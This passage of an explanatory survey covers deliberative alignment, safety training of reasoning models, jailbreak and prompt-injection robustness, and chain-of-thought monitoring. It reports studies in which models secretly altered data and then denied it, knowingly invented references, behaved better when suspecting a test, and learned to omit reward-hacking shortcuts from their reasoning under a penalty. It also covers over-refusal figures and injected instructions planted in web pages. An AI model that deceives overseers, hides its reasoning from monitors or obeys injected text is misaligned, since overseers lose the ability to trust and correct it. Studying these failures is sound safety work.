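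A label may indicate only that a response was bad, not which rule it broke or how borderline the case was. A chain of thought that quotes the rule and applies it includes both of these details.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes deliberative alignment as "constitutional AI + chain of thought". This is a fair summary, but it omits that the model also learns the text of the rules through the chain of thought.

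### What each stage contributes

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) reports ablations, experiments that leave out part of a method to see what that part does. The results indicate that fine-tuning gives the model a strong initial tendency to reason about the rules, and that reinforcement learning then refines this reasoning.

That division of labour fits what is known about reinforcement learning on maths, which can strengthen only what a model already writes. A model that has never read a specification will hardly ever quote one. With reinforcement learning alone, it could still learn to refuse, but it would have to infer the rules from the judge's scores, which OpenAI set out to avoid. With fine-tuning alone, the model would see only a fixed set of examples and never practise on the new mistakes it makes, as in the self-correction experiments.

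Guan and colleagues also report strong generalisation to safety scenarios unlike those in the training data. One would hope for this from a model that has learned a rule, because the rule against helping with a crime is the same in any language or cipher. The ROT13 example doesn't prove that o1 generalises this way, though, because its safety data may have included encoded requests.

The method has been harder to assess on rules about a model's own conduct. *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti scheming training* used it to train models not to take covert actions, in which a model secretly works against what its developers or users want. Covert actions became less frequent, but the models' chains of thought often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so some of the improvement may come from models suspecting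 a test.

### Attempts outside OpenAI

OpenAI did not release its training data, so outside researchers built their own. The best-documented dataset is STAR-1, for which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. They wrote a policy for each of eight categories, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. DeepSeek-R1 then answered every request with the relevant policy in its prompt.

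GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 10 on safety, on whether it used only the relevant rules, and on the soundness of its reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three. The researchers selected 1,000 of these, balancing categories and sources, and fine-tuned five R1-Distill models on them. Fine-tuning the model with 8 billion weights took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

| Model | Safety, ordinary chat version (%) | Safety, R1-Distill (%) | Safety after STAR-1 (%) | Reasoning, R1-Distill (%) | Reasoning after STAR-1 (%) |
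|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | 81.6 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 80.7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 85.0 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 86.5 | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 88.0 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

The second column of figures shows that learning to reason does not by itself make a model safe. The R1-Distill models, which did not go through R1's final stage of training with its safety reward, were much less safe than ordinary chat models of the same size. Training them on a thousand examples closed most of that gap and lowered their reasoning scores by about one point on average.

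The safety scores don't show whether a model also refuses harmless requests. They are the percentage of safe responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. Over-refusal is a real possibility because all the training examples came from harmful requests too. The reasoning tests would reveal a model that refused everything, but not one that refuses harmless questions because they sound dangerous.

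OpenAI's model learned from chains of thought that it had written itself. STAR-1 instead uses distillation, fine-tuning smaller models on R1's reasoning, with no further training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, studied what can go wrong in this kind of transfer. They paired seven reasoning models as teachers with six small chat models as students, and trained the students on data from STAR-1's larger pool. A safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. A weak teacher could also greatly harm a student's general ability. The largest student, with 14 billion weights, lost 48% to 57% of its score on general tests after learning from a teacher with 1.5 billion.

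The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. In many cases where a student's single response had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe. The students had evidently learned to reason about the rules but did not apply them consistently.

To find out where the unsafe responses came from, the researchers compared each student with a copy of itself from before the safety training. They ran both on the same text and measured how similar their internal activations were at the final token. The similarity was higher for unsafe responses, which suggests that these came from habits that the training had not changed. Picking the response with the lowest similarity out of eight made the students safer:

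| Change in successful attacks | DAN (%) | WildJailbreak (%) | StrongREJECT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, after fine-tuning | +1.5 | −0.3 | +2.6 |
| Response the model was most certain of, after fine-tuning | +46.2 | +75.5 | +87.2 |
| Response least like the old model, after fine-tuning | −28.2 | −31.3 | −35.4 |
| Response least like the old model, after reinforcement learning | −21.9 | −35.3 | −48.0 |

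DAN, WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT are collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised. The reductions show how much the selection helped, not how much unsafe behaviour survived the training. The last row shows that the old habits remained after reinforcement learning. The second row is perhaps the most worrying, since the students' most confident responses were the least safe.

Choosing the response least like the old model's may simply favour refusals and other unusual text. Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse, so any response that helps the user, harmful or not, will resemble what the old model would have written. The selection also lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school maths and 11.4% on MMLU, where there is nothing to refuse, which supports this explanation. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and left the students' original weights unchanged,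 and this may preserve more old behaviour than full fine-tuning does.

The mismatch between teacher and student cannot arise in OpenAI's version, because both are the same model. Old habits could still survive, since o1's safety training also started from a model that had learned only to be helpful.

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that open models learn better from varied example cases than from a fixed list of rules. They apply reinforcement learning to the model's own reasoning about such cases, and report fewer harmful responses and fewer refusals of harmless requests.

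In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model drafts a short summary of its answer in its chain of thought, checks the summary against the safety policy, and only then responds. A jailbreak can disguise a request so well that even a strong model misses its purpose, but the purpose is usually clear from the answer. For example, a request for a story about a forger may look harmless until the summary includes instructions for making a false passport.

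The 80,426 training examples include ordinary and disguised requests, both harmful and harmless. The harmless disguised requests teach the model not to refuse everything that looks like a jailbreak. An uncensored model wrote the harmful drafts because most other models would have refused. Training on as few as 500 of the examples worked about as well as training on the full set. However, the chain of thought may now contain dangerous material, so the developer has to hide it from users. A later variant uses reinforcement learning to make the drafts safe too.

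### From refusing to answering in part

OpenAI's specification allowed for safe completions from the start, but the training of o1 and o3 still centred on whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this could fail. They asked o3 for the technical details of igniting a firework composition from a distance. o3 answered fully when the request was worded like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. It had based its decision on the user's apparent intent, which depended on wording the user controlled.

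For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI moved the decision from the request to the response. The fine-tuning stage works as before, except that the model now chooses between a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. The larger change is in reinforcement learning, where two reward models score each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (*h*) and one for safety (*s*). The reward is their product:

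$$r = h \cdot s$$

A complete answer to a dangerous question might have *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might have *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that points to safe alternatives could have *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, for a reward of 0.6. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would not work, because the dangerous answer would then get a reward of 1, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1. Both reward models receive only the request and the final response, so the chain of thought is not scored, as with o1.

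OpenAI rewrote the policy on wrongdoing to match. The old version required a refusal whenever a request came too close to asking for "advice or instructions". The new test is whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. The model can now give a broad overview of how car thieves work, unless the user states a clear intention to do harm.

Yuan and colleagues tested the change on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new training made responses safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. The researchers also scored the safe responses for helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. The gain on malicious prompts partly reflects the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1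 and a refusal with safety information 2, so adding that information to refusals is enough to raise the average.

OpenAI used safe completions in every GPT-5 model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a safety approach similar to that of earlier models in the series, with additional measures for cybersecurity.

Anthropic researchers have tried teaching the rules earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) take a pretrained model and train it first on synthetic documents that discuss its specification, and only then on examples of good behaviour. Two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The examples alone can evidently be interpreted in more than one way, which was OpenAI's complaint about labels.

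A model may know a specification and still break it when a user pushes back. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note that it is unclear how well models follow these long documents under adversarial pressure over many turns. They propose testing this by splitting each developer's specification into statements that can be checked one at a time, 205 for Anthropic's.

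## Do reasoning models resist jailbreaks better?

A model trained on safety rules still has to recognize when one applies, and a jailbreak is meant to prevent that. OpenAI argues that time to reason helps. A model that answers immediately has to rely on how a request looks on the surface, so a harmful request may pass as harmless if its disguise is unlike anything in the model's safety training. Reasoning first lets the model work out what the user wants, recall the relevant rule and apply it, as o1 did with the encoded question about untraceable payments. In the announcement of o1, OpenAI called this kind of reasoning "more robust to out-of-distribution scenarios", meaning cases unlike those in training.

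Developers had good reason to want a new defence. The standard one, adversarial training, trains a model on attacks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, an OpenAI paper, write its goal as

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{t \in T} L\big(f(t(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a request, *y* is the right response, *T* is a set of disguises, and *L* is a penalty for responding wrongly. For each request, the developer looks for the disguise that leads to the largest penalty, then trains the model *f* to respond correctly despite it. But *T* can include only disguises the developer has thought of. Attackers find others and the developer trains against those, a cycle the researchers compare to whack-a-mole. They add that language models have grown enormously without becoming much harder to attack. If reasoning helps with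 disguises that nobody foresaw, it offers a way out of this cycle.

### OpenAI's comparison with GPT-4o

OpenAI published these scores with the announcement of o1. They run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Harmful requests, jailbreaks and edge cases | 0.714 | 0.934 |
| Most toxic conversations in WildChat | 0.945 | 0.971 |
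| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.770 | 0.960 |
| StrongREJECT jailbreaks (goodness@0.1) | 0.220 | 0.840 |
| Harmless requests answered, OpenAI's own set | 0.910 | 0.930 |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 0.924 | 0.976 |

The first four rows give the share of responses that were safe under OpenAI's policies. WildChat is a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI used the 200 that scored highest in each category of harmful content. The human-written jailbreaks came from red-teamers, whose job is to attack a model to find its weaknesses. The failure rate on those jailbreaks fell from 23% to 4%. GPT-4o already responded safely to almost all plain harmful requests.

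The StrongREJECT score is a harsher measure. For each harmful request, the testers try every jailbreak in a collection and average the safety of the worst tenth of the responses, then average these results over all the requests. Zaremba and colleagues used a version with 35 jailbreaks, so only the worst three or four responses to each request counted. A model that responded safely to 31 of the 35 and harmfully to the other four would score about zero on that request, although it was safe 89% of the time. GPT-4o's score of 0.22 therefore means that at least a few jailbreaks worked for most requests, not that 78% of the jailbreaks worked. The score suits the threat because an attacker can try many jailbreaks and needs only one to work.

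The last two rows measure over-refusal, which safety scores alone can't show, by giving the share of harmless requests that the model answered. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report on the finished model, includes examples such as a request to translate "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish and a question from the XSTest benchmark about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. o1-preview answered more of these requests than GPT-4o did, so it had not become safer just by refusing more.

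Later models kept most of the improvement. The finished o1 scored 0.92 on the challenging set and 0.94 on XSTest, slightly below o1-preview but above GPT-4o on both. The smaller o1-mini answered 90% of the harmless requests in OpenAI's own set, just under GPT-4o's 91%. On requests that combined text and images, o1 answered 96% of the harmless ones, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, but its safety score on the harmful ones was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

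OpenAI took the results as evidence that robustness benefits directly from the ability to reason. But o1-preview also differed from GPT-4o in its safety training, which taught it the rules and how to reason about them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of that training. The same problem affects another result in the system card. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who must not give away the answer, and then had a user try to trick it. GPT-4o kept to the instruction 33% of the time and o1 95%. But OpenAI had trained o1 on examples of conflicting instructions from users, developers and OpenAI itself to teach it whose instructions take priority, which would help a model in this test whether or not it reasoned.

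### One base model, two kinds of training

DeepSeek's R1 and V3 allow a closer comparison, since both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. DeepSeek wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of risk and translated them into English, which made 1,120 in all. It asked them plainly, and then again with jailbreaks drawn at random from a collection of 2,232. GPT-4o judged the responses. An unsafe response broke ethical or safety standards. A rejection was a bare refusal, either by the model or by a filter around it. Anything else counted as safe, typically an answer that acknowledged the risk and gave suitable warnings. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* gives the results:

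| Model | Unsafe, plain (%) | Unsafe, jailbreak (%) | Rejected, plain (%) | Rejected, jailbreak (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2 | 85.9 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| V3 | 17.6 | 36.4 | 8.1 | 8.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 50.4 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 | 17.1 | 57.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 | 3.6 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (chat version) | 13.8 | 29.7 | 5.4 | 25.2 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 | 87.3 |
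| V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3 | 2.3 | 25.4 | 46.5 |

R1 was by far the easiest model to jailbreak, and o1 was the hardest of those tested without DeepSeek's filter. Both are reasoning models, so learning to reason does not by itself make a model resist jailbreaks. It may even have made R1 more vulnerable to them, since jailbreaks more than tripled R1's rate of unsafe responses but roughly doubled V3's.

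R1 and V3 also had different safety training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap. DeepSeek's test in 50 languages, which used plain questions without jailbreaks, helps narrow down the cause. It gave five points for a safe response, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe response. R1 earned 74.2% of the possible points and V3 earned 75.3%. In these tests, the two models were far apart only when the request was disguised, where reasoning was supposed to help.

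Other reasoning models show a similar loss of safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) tested models trained on harmless reasoning data, such as mathematics, science and code. After this training, the share of harmful requests in StrongREJECT that succeeded rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. Some models were trained with fine-tuning alone, some with reinforcement learning alone, and some with both, so the problem isn't specific to distillation.

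In between 20% and 60% of the successes, the model's own reasoning led it to comply. In more than 85% of these cases, its chain of thought had correctly recognised that the request was harmful or illegal. OpenAI's argument depends on a model recognising a harmful request and then following a rule about how to respond. These models recognised the harm but lacked a rule strong enough to decide the response.

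### What else could explain o1's score?

o1 gave few unsafe responses partly because it gave few responses of any other kind. Under jailbreaks it rejected 79.8% of the questions and answered 8.1% safely, while V3 answered 54.7% safely. Even without a jailbreak, o1 rejected half of the questions. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's low figures for over-refusal, because DeepSeek's questions concerned risky subjects and OpenAI's were harmless. It does mean that o1 often refused where a careful answer was possible.

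The refusals may not all have come from o1 itself. DeepSeek could test its own models with and without a filter, but it could reach o1 only through OpenAI's service, and it presumes that OpenAI had strict filters. OpenAI confirmed in the system card that it used separate moderation models with o1 for the most egregious content. DeepSeek's own filter cut R1's unsafe responses to jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3% and raised its rejections from 1.9% to 87.3%. Those figures are similar to o1's, although R1 without the filter was the least resistant model in the study.

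Another reason for caution is that GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, also rejected most of the jailbroken questions. The jailbreaks raised its rate of unsafe responses from 22.0% to 30.4%, a relative increase of 38%, and o1's from 9.0% to 12.1%, an increase of 34%. In this test, o1 was safer than GPT-4o with or without a jailbreak, but the jailbreaks made both models worse in about the same proportion. GPT-4o may look so much better here than on StrongREJECT because a random jailbreak is a weaker test than the most effective tenth of a collection.

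The judge, GPT-4o, adds some uncertainty too. Its labels matched human labels more than 95% of the time in a sample, but for the jailbreak test DeepSeek rewrote its instructions to put more emphasis on traps in the prompt. Part of the rise from plain to jailbroken questions could therefore come from stricter judging. This is unlikely to explain the 50-point difference between R1 and V3, since all the models faced the same judge.

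How safe R1 appears also depends on whether the judge sees its chain of thought. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without the filter scored 58.0% when DeepSeek hid the chain of thought from the judge and 35.0% when the judge saw it. V3 scored 67.0%. So in many cases R1's final response was acceptable but its reasoning was not. DeepSeek attributes R1's poor result on this benchmark largely to copyright, since R1 does not refuse requests such as one for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". That makes the low score less alarming than if it came from dangerous instructions. On two of the other benchmarks, showing the judge the chain of thought raised the score by about a point.

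### Giving the same model more time

Comparisons between models change several things at once. Zaremba and colleagues instead kept each model the same and varied how long it reasoned. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini at several levels of test-time compute, without training the models against the attacks or telling them what kind of attack to expect. They also varied the attacker's resources, such as the number of attempts.

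Most of their tasks had an unambiguous rule. In one, the model had to solve a maths problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled this text and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or seven times the correct value. In another, the model had to use a web page to answer a question, but the attacker had inserted instructions in the page to write "COMPROMISED" instead. Hiding instructions like this is called prompt injection.

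In the maths tasks, for any fixed amount of attacker resources, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In the web task, it reached zero in most settings. The decline was not always steady, because some attacks tried to make the model give seven times the right answer, and at the lowest levels of compute the model sometimes could not yet do what the attacker wanted. These attacks worked once the model reasoned a little longer, then failed when it reasoned for much longer.

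On harmful requests, whether more compute helped depended on how clear the rule was. The researchers first kept only the 60 StrongREJECT requests that definitely violated OpenAI's policies and combined them with known jailbreaks. The model's score for resisting these attacks rose almost steadily with compute. They then let another model attack freely, with up to 25 attempts per topic and feedback after each failure. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level of compute, and longer reasoning made little difference.

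Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to the test than to the models. Much of the requested information also has legitimate uses, so a response could follow OpenAI's rules and still count as a success for the attacker. Even people often disagree about whether such a response is harmful. But if that explanation is right, the rules are the weak point, because the model applied them correctly and the attacker still got useful material. Most rules about real harms leave room for this kind of disagreement, unlike an instruction to ignore the text between two markers.

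The researchers also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of compute, without telling them which level they faced. At each level, the team continued until it had 20 successful prompts, and then tried the prompts from the other four levels:

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked (%) | 36 | 30 | 21 | 20 | 19 |

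Raising reasoning from the lowest level to the highest doubled the work needed for a successful jailbreak, but resistance did not improve between the second and fourth levels. Of the 80 prompts taken from other levels, about 29 worked on the model at the lowest level and about 15 at the highest. Extra reasoning made attacks harder for skilled people but did not come close to stopping them.

### Four conditions for a safe response

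Zaremba and colleagues list what a model needs if it is to respond safely while under attack:

1. It can separate its input into parts, so that it can tell instructions from mere data and knows whose instructions come first.
2. There is a safety specification that covers what to allow, what to refuse and how to settle conflicts.
3. The model knows that specification, whether from its prompt or from training.
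4. It can apply the specification to a particular case, including one unlike any in its training.

More reasoning helps only with the fourth. The researchers compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge. Extra time can improve a judge's decisions, but it cannot close loopholes in the law or supply a law the judge has never read.

These conditions plausibly explain the difference between o1 and R1. o1 had learned the text of its rules and practised applying them. R1's safety training relied mainly on a reward model that scored its responses, so it may have had no written rule to recall when it reasoned about a disguised request. If so, R1 is weak on the third condition, and its long chain of thought cannot make up for that. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by giving R1 the same safety training as o1 and repeating DeepSeek's comparison.

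### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In the OpenAI experiments, an attack counted as successful only if it affected the final response. Wu, Xiang and colleagues examined what happens if the chain of thought counts too, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (NeurIPS 2025). They tested 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights, from the R1, Qwen and Phi families and from STAR-1, the safety-trained models described earlier. They varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens, using software that made a model answer when it reached the set length and added "Wait" to keep it reasoning if it tried to stop sooner.

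When only the final response counted, the results agreed with OpenAI's. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with a reasoning limit of 100 tokens and about 75% with a limit of 16,000. Over the same range, it went from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its prompt to resisting 80%. In both tests, the prompt contained an explicit rule, and longer reasoning gave the model more opportunity to take the rule into account. Longer reasoning had no clear benefit on plainly harmful requests. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length.

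When the evaluation included the chain of thought, longer reasoning made every result worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's resistance to prompt injection dropped from about 90% to below 20%, and its resistance to extraction fell by about 60 points. The models' resistance to harmful requests fell by between 20% and 40%.

Some decline is inevitable, because lengthening a text can add forbidden material but can't remove any. The chance of a leak grows with the number of tokens, just as pass@k grows with the number of attempts. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing forbidden material, a chain of 100 tokens reveals some about 1% of the time, and a chain of 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time.

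Wu and colleagues point out that how much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who injects instructions usually wants to change the model's final response, so an instruction that appears only in the reasoning does little harm. But a leaked password or instructions for doing something dangerous do as much harm in the chain of thought as in the answer. The result therefore matters most for open models like R1, whose reasoning anyone can read. It also fits R1's 23-point loss on HarmBench when the judge saw the chain of thought.

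OpenAI hides o1's chain of thought from users, partly for monitoring. Hiding it also removes most of the risk, but participants in a public competition got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that uses software tools while it reasons can also do something harmful before it writes any answer. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their reasoning. One Phi model avoided every unsafe call with 100 tokens of reasoning but only about 87% of them with 8,000. The tools were not real, so this is early evidence. More generally, attackers can target the reasoning itself, and a longer chain of thought gives them more opportunities to do so.

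### When the benefit disappears, and when it returns

Longer reasoning also did much less for images. When Zaremba and colleagues showed a version of o1 pictures altered to mislead an image model, it misclassified 46% of them, and it still misclassified 39% at the highest level of compute shown. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), accepted at ICLR 2026, tries to explain why reasoning reduces the success rate of some attacks to zero and barely affects others.

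They hypothesize that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can obey an instruction to ignore an attack only if it can still follow instructions during the attack. If a manipulated image has already distorted what the model perceives, the model has no reliable information to reason from.

The researchers tested this on three similar models that read text and images, one with no training against altered images, one with some and one with a great deal. On ordinary image tasks under attack, the three averaged 1.0%, 20.1% and 61.5%. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image, and measured how hard it was to force each model to produce a sentence the attacker had chosen. They used a loss that falls as the sentence becomes more likely, so a higher loss means the model is harder to attack. The instruction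 raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1 for the model with the most training against altered images, but only from 7.0 to 7.2 for the model with some. The model with no such training became easier to attack, and the attack succeeded.

A reasoning model, the 20-billion-parameter version of InternVL 3.5, showed the same pattern. Longer reasoning helped it little under attack until the researchers retrained only the part that processes images to handle altered images. After that, longer reasoning helped considerably.

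These are mostly attacks on images, so we may not learn much from them about jailbreaks written in ordinary language. If the hypothesis does extend to text, developers would still need adversarial training, because reasoning would work best on models already trained against similar attacks. This would also explain R1's results, since a model with little training on disguised requests would gain little from reasoning about them.

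### Jailbreak resistance in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still says, in a general passage on reasoning models, that reasoning helps them follow policies and resist attempts to get round the rules. But it attributes Astra's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to new robustness training, a form of adversarial training in which other models generate the attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol is also a reasoning model, so reasoning as such cannot explain the difference.

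OpenAI tested Astra without the filters that protect it in public use, so filters could not have affected the results, as they may have in DeepSeek's figures for o1. One test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, half of them from an attacker model that had played no part in training. The other used attackers that adapted to Astra's responses over several turns. OpenAI counted Astra as successful only if it withstood every attack in a series. By that standard, a model that resists 98% of attacks has only a 36% chance of succeeding against a series of 50, if the attacks are independent. Astra did better than earlier models on both tests, including against attackers unlike those in its training.

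In a separate post on the path to Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap may exaggerate the progress. According to the system card, the prompts in its fixed set were built to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly on them, and the same may be true of the cybersecurity set. The 8.5% of requests that Astra didn't refuse is still a lot if an attacker can keep trying.

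Astra did even better against prompt injection, where the rule is usually clear. It resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so the share that succeeded fell by a factor of about 18. This matches the earlier contrast between clear and unclear rules, although training against the attacks may explain much of the improvement.

OpenAI reports that Astra is safer on harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones than the two previous generations. However, OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests, including some with legitimate uses, from accounts it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

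The StrongREJECT test, on which o1-preview first stood out, has become too easy. For its GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI discarded the examples that all its models, including the old GPT-4o, handled safely. On the remaining examples, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 did better than the previous one, but the version for quick answers did worse than its predecessor, partly because of grader errors. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) counts jailbreaks among the persistent weaknesses of leading models.

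### Filters outside the model

No leading developer relies on the model's own judgement alone. DeepSeek, for example, adds a filter. After each turn, a program checks the user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to V3 with a list of safety standards, and V3 decides whether to withdraw the response. V3 only has to judge what has already been written, not help the user. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who offers R1 to the public add something similar.

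The filter also raised R1's rejections on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%. Unsafe responses fell by less, from 25.2% to 8.5%, so a good part of what the filter blocked was safe. OpenAI's results for o1-preview had suggested that reasoning could reduce unsafe responses and over-refusal at once, but a strict filter brings back some of the over-refusal.

OpenAI combines the model's own refusals with classifiers (smaller models trained to detect misuse) and later checks for abuse across accounts. Some of the classifiers it added for GPT-5.6 read the model's internal activations instead of its text. Anthropic has classifiers for requests related to chemical and biological weapons, and runs a bounty programme that pays outsiders who find ways past them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it aimed to build an internal method that finds at least as many serious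 jailbreaks as the programme's hundreds of participants combined. It declared the goal met in October 2026, after comparing an automated system's results with those of bounties that ran from April to September.

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in an essay that the company wanted its safety and security measures to keep pace with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

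## Does the written reasoning show what the model is doing?

OpenAI's second safety argument for o1, after the one about jailbreaks, was that people can read a chain of thought and look for trouble, such as signs that the model is manipulating a user. OpenAI notes in the o1 system card that, until then, the only record of a model's working was its activations, large blocks of numbers from which researchers could extract only simple concepts.

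A model's own account of its behaviour is a poor substitute for its chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, put o1 in artificial situations where the goal in its instructions conflicted with what its developers or users wanted. In one, o1 secretly altered data in 19% of cases. When the testers confronted it about such actions, it denied them or made up an explanation 99% of the time. Apollo could not see o1's chain of thought, so it had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning.

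OpenAI hides the raw text from users too, and shows them a summary written by another model. In the announcement, OpenAI gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring. OpenAI did not want users to see reasoning that broke its rules, and hiding the text let it avoid training the reasoning to follow them. Such training might have removed the signs that a monitor looks for. OpenAI therefore wrote that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought", and it trained the summarising model to avoid forbidden content instead.

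The argument assumes that the text is legible, meaning a reader can follow it, and faithful, meaning it reflects what led to the answer. OpenAI stated this assumption in the announcement, and wrote in the system card that it was wary the text might not meet this standard "even now".

In an early test of monitoring, OpenAI had GPT-4o look for deception in 102,443 responses that o1-preview gave to synthetic prompts, including their chains of thought. GPT-4o flagged 180, or 0.17%. In about half of these, o1-preview had withheld information because of a policy it had imagined. In 43 of the 180, it had made something up, and its chain of thought suggested that it knew. When one user asked for papers on a topic, for example, the chain of thought indicated that the model could not look any up, but the answer listed some anyway. The answer alone would have looked like an ordinary list of references.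 The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small set of known cases, but the 0.17% excludes any deception that left no trace in the text.

### What an outcome reward ignores

If a clear chain of thought and a garbled one lead to the right answer equally often, GRPO with an outcome reward strengthens both equally. Nothing in the reward keeps the text readable or makes the model write down a step it can do without writing.

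R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese is a visible result. Its base model had learned from text in both languages, and a correct answer earned the same reward whichever language the reasoning was in. For R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes an extra reward for language consistency:

$$r_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward. A chain with 900 English words out of 1,000 gets 0.9, and an all-English one gets 1. GRPO can magnify this small difference because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 rollouts are correct and only one mixes languages, that one gets an advantage of −3.87, however few non-English words it contains.

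To measure how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with and without it. Language consistency gradually got worse during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. With the reward, mathematics scores were about the same and programming scores were slightly lower. The effect on R1 itself, a far larger model, may have been different.

The language reward makes the text easier to read, but that does not make it more faithful. OpenAI avoids such rewards. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, the company reaffirmed in 2026 that it would not directly optimise the chains of thought of its leading models. Rewarding shorter, more readable or more consistent text could stop it from reliably reflecting the model's reasoning. DeepSeek's experiment measured only language consistency and benchmark scores, so it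 doesn't show whether this happened to R1.

### What a penalty teaches

A penalty on the content of the reasoning is riskier, because a model can avoid it by leaving things out of its reasoning. Suppose a model is learning to program and sometimes writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In a group of 16 rollouts, ten fail, two solve the problem properly and four take the shortcut. Three of those four mention the shortcut in the chain of thought. With an outcome reward alone, all six passing rollouts get an advantage of +1.29.

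If a penalty cancels the reward whenever the chain of thought mentions a shortcut, the three open shortcuts drop to −0.48, while the two proper solutions and the silent shortcut rise to +2.08. The penalty therefore strengthens the silent shortcut as much as the proper solutions. On a hard problem, it may be easier for the model to stop mentioning the shortcut than to find a real solution.

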